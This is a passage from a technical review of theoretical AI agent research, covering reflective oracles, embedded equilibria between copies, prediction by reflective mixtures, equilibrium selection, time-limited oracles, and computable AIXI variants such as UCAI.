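The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium for such players. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player follows an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens, though they can be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. An *embedded equilibrium* instead requires players to judge deviations by a shared rule, based on a probability distribution over the ways the players' policies might be related. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of both kinds, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would gain by defecting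 if the other's policy stayed the same.

In infinitely repeated games where all players see all actions, embedded best responders with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If each player's prior treats all the policies as independent, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to approximate Nash equilibria.

### Identical copies can act differently

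The argument for cooperating with a copy assumes that both copies make the same choice. A reflective oracle does not guarantee this, because it answers every call with fresh randomness. Two copies with the same history send the same query, but if the actions they are choosing between are equally good, they can receive different answers and choose differently.

In the earlier game where two drivers are rewarded for choosing the same side of the road, some reflective oracles make each driver choose by tossing a separate fair coin. The drivers then choose different sides half the time, even if they are identical and in identical situations.

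Separate random draws also undermine cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent knows that its copy cooperates with probability 0.9 and that the copy's choice is drawn separately from its own. Cooperating is then worth $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ and defecting is worth $1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 2.8$. If one draw determined both choices, cooperating would be worth 2 and defecting 1.

One remedy is for a program that simulates a universe to record the oracle's first answer to each query and reuse it whenever an agent in that universe sends the same query again. The copies would then always act alike. The program $L$, which does the opposite of the oracle's answer about it, would still cause no contradiction, because the oracle would only have to be right about new runs of $L$, each with its own record of answers.

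The trouble comes from universes that may stop producing symbols. Programs in the reflective class restart at each step with only the history as input, so they lose any stored answers. To continue consistently, a program has to work out which stored answers fit the history, which requires dividing the probability of a longer history by that of a shorter one. If the universe never stops, the program can estimate both probabilities with the oracle.

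Now suppose that a universe begins by storing a random answer that is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Stored answer | What the universe prints |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 forever |
| 0 | Nothing until program $n$ halts, then a single 1, then 0 forever |

After a first 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 1 if program $n$ never halts, and with probability ½ if it halts. Estimating this probability for every $n$ would solve the halting problem, which is impossible with a limit-computable reflective oracle. Completion does not help, because it fills in missing probabilities for the next symbol, and here the probability may have gone missing at an earlier step. We also can't exclude all such universes from the class, because no program can recognise them in general.

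### Learning a rule for part of a sequence

Kusum studies how well a dominant mixture of the reflective class predicts a sequence of bits when a rule governs only some of them. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum recounts a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that the ordinary universal mixture can fail to learn even this rule. A normalised version learns all computable rules of this kind that fix the bits exactly.

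The reflective mixture $\xi$ also learns rules that give only probabilities, or a range such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". Where there is no rule, the range is from 0 to 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance between $\xi$'s prediction at step $t$ and the permitted range. For every source of bits that obeys the rule,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \leq \tfrac12 (K + C)\ln 2,$$

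where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If $K + C = 100$, the bound is about 35, so we should expect fewer than 3,500 predictions that miss the range by more than 0.1.

The proof compares $\xi$ with a hypothesis that copies $\xi$'s predictions but moves each one to the nearest permitted value. A program can estimate $\xi$'s predictions with the oracle, so this hypothesis belongs to the class that $\xi$ dominates. The hypothesis therefore can't predict much better than $\xi$ in total, which limits how often $\xi$'s predictions can break the rule. This argument fails for the ordinary mixture because the mixture's predictions are only limit-computable and the corrected hypothesis can fall outside the class.

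A similar comparison shows that $\xi$ is *calibrated* on every sequence, computable or not. For example, we can take the steps at which $\xi$ gives the next bit a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 of being 1, and give less weight to predictions near the ends of that range. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted frequency of 1s and the weighted average prediction tends to zero. If $\xi$ kept predicting too low on these steps, a hypothesis that raised those predictions slightly would gain an unlimited advantage over it, which would contradict dominance.

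Kusum also constructs a dominant mixture whose predictions are enough to reconstruct every hypothesis in the class. The construction reserves the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Any sequence passes through at most one of them. The predictions of all the hypotheses form a single list, and at the $n$th reserved history the new mixture predicts a 1 with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 p$, where $p$ is the $n$th prediction on the list. For example, a prediction of 0.6 there encodes $p = 0.8$. The new mixture gives every string at least a third of the probability that $\xi$ does, so it is still dominant. Whether the predictions of $\xi$ itself are enough to reconstruct every hypothesis is unresolved.

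Kusum's theorems are about prediction, without actions or rewards, but they apply to a sequence that records an agent's actions and percepts as bits. If a computable rule determines the percepts from the history and the current action, $\xi$ learns that rule along the actual sequence, however the agent chooses its actions. To act optimally, though, an agent must also predict what would follow the actions it does not take, and the error bound does not cover those predictions.

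## What do these results assume, and what do they say about real computers?

The multi-agent results assume that all the agents consult the same reflective oracle, and the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they play. No computer has such an oracle. An ordinary program can run a search whose guesses converge to one oracle's answers, but no program can calculate how long the search must run to be accurate. Other approaches make good behaviour computable by accepting a little less reward, excluding some environments or limiting an agent's computation time.

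### What the shared oracle decides

Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot contact each other. Each goes to the harbour or the station. Meeting at the harbour is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the station is worth 0.5, and missing each other is worth 0. If the other friend goes to the harbour with probability $q$, the harbour is worth $q$ and the station is worth $(1-q)/2$. The comparison program therefore outputs *harbour* with probability

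$$\tfrac12\left(q - \tfrac{1-q}{2} + 1\right) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 q,$$

which is above ½ exactly when $q$ is above ⅓. This leaves three consistent possibilities:

| Each friend's chance of going to the harbour | What happens | Value to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They meet at the harbour | 1 |
| 0 | They meet at the station | 0.5 |
| ⅓ | They miss each other four times in nine | ⅓ |

Each row is produced by some reflective oracle, and nothing in the definition favours the first row, although both friends would prefer it. The backtracking search for a limit-computable oracle chooses a row arbitrarily. Suppose the friends' two queries come first on its list and *harbour* counts as the output 1. If the search tries small answer probabilities first, it starts both queries at 0, and the friends end up at the station. If it tries large ones first, they end up at the harbour.

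Now suppose the friends have different oracles, one that selects the harbour and one that selects the station. The first friend's oracle correctly describes what the second friend's program would do if the program called that oracle. But the program calls the other oracle, so one friend goes to the harbour, the other goes to the station, and both get 0.

Game theorists call the problem of choosing among several equilibria *equilibrium selection*. A shared reflective oracle solves this problem by assumption, because it fixes an equilibrium for every game in advance, including games that nobody has played. Real players often need negotiation or an existing convention to coordinate, and the theory models neither.

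The oracle also influences players who start without knowing each other's policies, because it fills in the missing probability in their initial beliefs. Suppose the programs in the mixture $\zeta$ give *harbour* a probability of 0.25 and *station* a probability of 0.6 at the first step. The completed probability of *harbour* then lies between 0.25 and 0.4, and different oracles may put it on different sides of ⅓. If the friends care only about the next reward, which side it falls on determines where both go first.

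If the players use different oracles, the convergence theorem no longer applies. One player's policy may not be computable with the other player's oracle, so the other player's beliefs may lack a grain of truth.

### Who could share an oracle?

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. They point out that a self-predicting agent needs only its own oracle, which it uses for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. They expect the convergence results to hold even if the real environment never calls an oracle, as long as that environment belongs to the agent's class. The class includes every estimable environment that never stops.

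More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle may be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. But a culture has conventions for only a few games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, whereas a reflective oracle covers all of them.

However, the players in a particular game may not need to share a whole oracle. If the programs in some set query the oracle only about one another, they behave identically under any two oracles that agree on all queries about those programs. The friends' two comparison programs form such a set, so it is enough for the friends' oracles to agree about those two programs. A player with beliefs about all oracle-computable policies needs much more agreement, because its mixture includes every program. A common culture is therefore a better model for players who already know which equilibrium to play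 than for players who have to learn about each other.

### What limit-computability offers in practice

For any finite list of histories, the search's estimates of reflective AIXI's action probabilities all eventually come within 0.001 of the true values and stay there. No program can calculate a sufficient running time for every history and every precision, because we could then use it to compute the action probabilities to any precision, which is impossible. There is also no way to tell from the search when its estimates have become accurate. Before then, backtracking can replace a good estimate with a bad one.

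The search is also far too slow to be practical. Testing a single candidate at level 50 takes more than $5 \times 10^{16}$ runs of at most 50 steps each.

A more basic limitation is that the guesses converge separately for each history, assuming no limit on how long the agent can compute before it acts. A real agent has to stop computing and act. If it runs the search for $2^t$ steps before its $t$th action, or for any other number of steps that a program can calculate in advance, then its policy is computable, and no computable policy is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The limit-computable policies that converge to equilibrium in every computable game therefore lose that guarantee when agents approximate them this way.

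Two agents that stop the search at different levels can also be wrong about each other. Suppose that the station is closed, so that going there is worth nothing, but that it takes a calculation of 500 steps to find this out. The harbour is worth 1 to each friend if they meet there and 0.2 to a friend who goes alone, so it is the better choice whatever the other friend does. Both friends use the search that tries small values first:

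- The first friend stops at level 100. The comparison programs have not finished by then, so the initial guess still stands. This friend goes to the station and expects to meet the other there.
- The second friend stops at level 1,000. The comparison programs have finished, and the search has had to change its guess. This friend goes to the harbour and also expects company, because the partial oracle answers queries about the first friend's program as if that program used the same partial oracle.

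The first friend gets 0 and the second gets 0.2, although each could have got 1. If both had stopped at level 100, they would have predicted each other correctly and met outside a closed station. The first friend could have learned of the closure by doing the calculation directly, which takes 500 steps, while testing one candidate at level 500 takes more than $2^{500}$ runs.

### Oracles for programs with a time limit

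A time-limited reflective oracle, described earlier, is computable because it has to be right only about programs that keep to the limit. Its answers can still take a great deal of computation. Suppose we want to know whether a logical formula with 20 yes-or-no variables can be true. A short program picks values for the variables at random and outputs 1 if they make the formula true. The probability that it outputs 1 is at least $2^{-20}$ if some values work and 0 if none do. A single query with threshold $2^{-21}$ therefore tells us whether the formula can be true.

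The same method works for any number of variables. The general problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, so a fast way to compute the oracle's answers would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast way to solve them all. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* argues that these oracles can also carry out very long calculations that need little memory, because each program can do a few steps and then query the oracle about a program that continues from there. A commenter found this proof unclear.

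The online post *bounded oracle induction* uses such an oracle to rebuild *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. The post states that no trader who keeps to the time limit can make unlimited profits in the resulting market while risking only a limited loss.

Equilibrium selection remains a problem under a time limit. The comparison programs for the meeting game are short, so all three rows of the table are still possible with a bounded oracle, and two friends with different bounded oracles can fail to meet.

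### Leaving out programs that never halt

An agent that accepts a small loss needs no oracle if its environment is known and never stops. However, epsilon-optimal AIXI is at best limit-computable for some universal machines. Another approach is to restrict the environments that the agent considers.

Hutter's AIXI*tl* makes AIXI computable by limiting both the length and the running time of the candidate programs. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) proposes UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), which has no length limit. Its candidates are programs in a language where every program halts, such as the typed lambda calculus, a formal system for defining functions. Such languages can still simulate a Turing machine for any fixed number of steps.

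UCAI looks ahead a finite number of steps and gives longer programs less weight. It can therefore run the candidates in order of length until the remaining ones have too little weight to matter, which gives the value of each action to any precision. Ties would still be a problem, so UCAI changes the weight of each program $q$ slightly:

$$2^{-\ell(q)}\left(1 - \delta\, d(q)\right).$$

Here $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, $\delta$ is a tiny number such as $2^{-64}$, and $d(q)$ is a random number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits come from infinitely many coin tosses.

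With a finite horizon, the agent has finitely many plans to compare. If some candidate environment rewards two plans differently, the random numbers $d(q)$ make the plans' values differ with probability 1. Katayama proves that UCAI can therefore choose its action in finite time with probability 1. If there is a deadline, UCAI can choose at random among the actions that are tied for best in the digits computed so far.

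Random perturbations make an optimal action computable here by removing ties, but in Foster and Young's version of Matching Pennies, removing ties prevents players from learning to predict each other.

However, UCAI does not belong to its own class. To evaluate the candidates, it has to be able to run every program in the language. No program in such a language can do this, because another program could then use it to run program $n$ on input $n$ and add 1 to the result. That other program would also have a number, and given that number as input, it would have to output 1 more than it does. A UCAI agent's beliefs are therefore not guaranteed to have a grain of truth when it meets another UCAI agent.

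Wyeth restricts the mixture differently in *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, a post from August 2026. AIXI's mixture includes semimeasures, but Wyeth's contains exactly the estimable measures. Wyeth's mixture is limit-computable, which Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured to be impossible.

The method treats each program's output as a series of narrowing ranges for the probabilities of strings. If the ranges contradict each other or the program gets stuck, the method keeps the ranges found so far and picks a fixed measure that fits them. For example, a program might output that the first bit is 1 with probability between 0.64 and 0.65 and then run forever. The rule Wyeth suggests goes through strings in alphabetical order and gives each as much probability as possible, so here the first bit is 1 with probability 0.64 and all later bits are 0.

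A program that estimates a measure keeps that measure, and every other program receives some estimable measure. We can compute the mixture only in the limit, because we cannot tell whether a program will never produce an output or just needs more time.

Wyeth suggests that this mixture would simplify AIXI by removing sequences that end. However, its conditional probabilities are only limit-computable, and it does not dominate the ordinary universal mixture, which predicts some sequences better. The mixture is also not one of the measures it mixes, because no program can estimate it. An agent that plans with it therefore cannot treat equally powerful agents as part of its environment, which is the main advantage of reflective AIXI.

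### What a larger time budget is worth

Even a computable optimal policy may take far too long to follow. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that must choose an action within a number of computation steps set by the length $n$ of the state's description. The environments are deterministic Markov decision processes with two actions, in which the agent always sees the complete state.

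Their *policy hierarchy theorem* compares two time budgets, $g(n)$ and $t(n)$, where $g(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$. For example, $g(n) = n^2$ and $t(n) = n^3$. According to the theorem, some environment has an optimal policy that needs at most a constant multiple of $t(n)$ steps, while every policy limited to $g(n)$ steps does arbitrarily worse. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if rewards have no upper limit, and on a scale from 0 to 1 it is at most 1.

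The proof uses the *time hierarchy theorems* of complexity theory, which imply that some yes-or-no questions can be solved within the larger time budget but not the smaller one. The policy hierarchy theorem also assumes a limit on the policy's program length. Without this limit, a fast program could store the answers for any finite list of states. A second theorem describes environments where the best fast policy is optimal on all the training tasks but arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones.

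Ghugare and colleagues also tested neural networks that repeat the same block of calculations to compute for longer without more parameters. On some difficult puzzles and manipulation tasks, increasing the number of repetitions from one to ten improved performance up to tenfold. On a 4 by 5 version of the puzzle Lights Out, a network with ten repetitions solved 72 per cent of the training tasks. A conventional deep network with about five times as many parameters and twice as much computation solved less than 1 per cent, so performance depends on how a network uses computation as well as how much it uses.

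Time limits can also make randomness useful again. Ghugare and colleagues point out that a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but may not have one among policies with limited computing time. Suppose the better action at each state is the answer to a yes-or-no question that no program can always answer within the limit. Every fast deterministic policy is then wrong at some states, where a coin toss would be right half the time.
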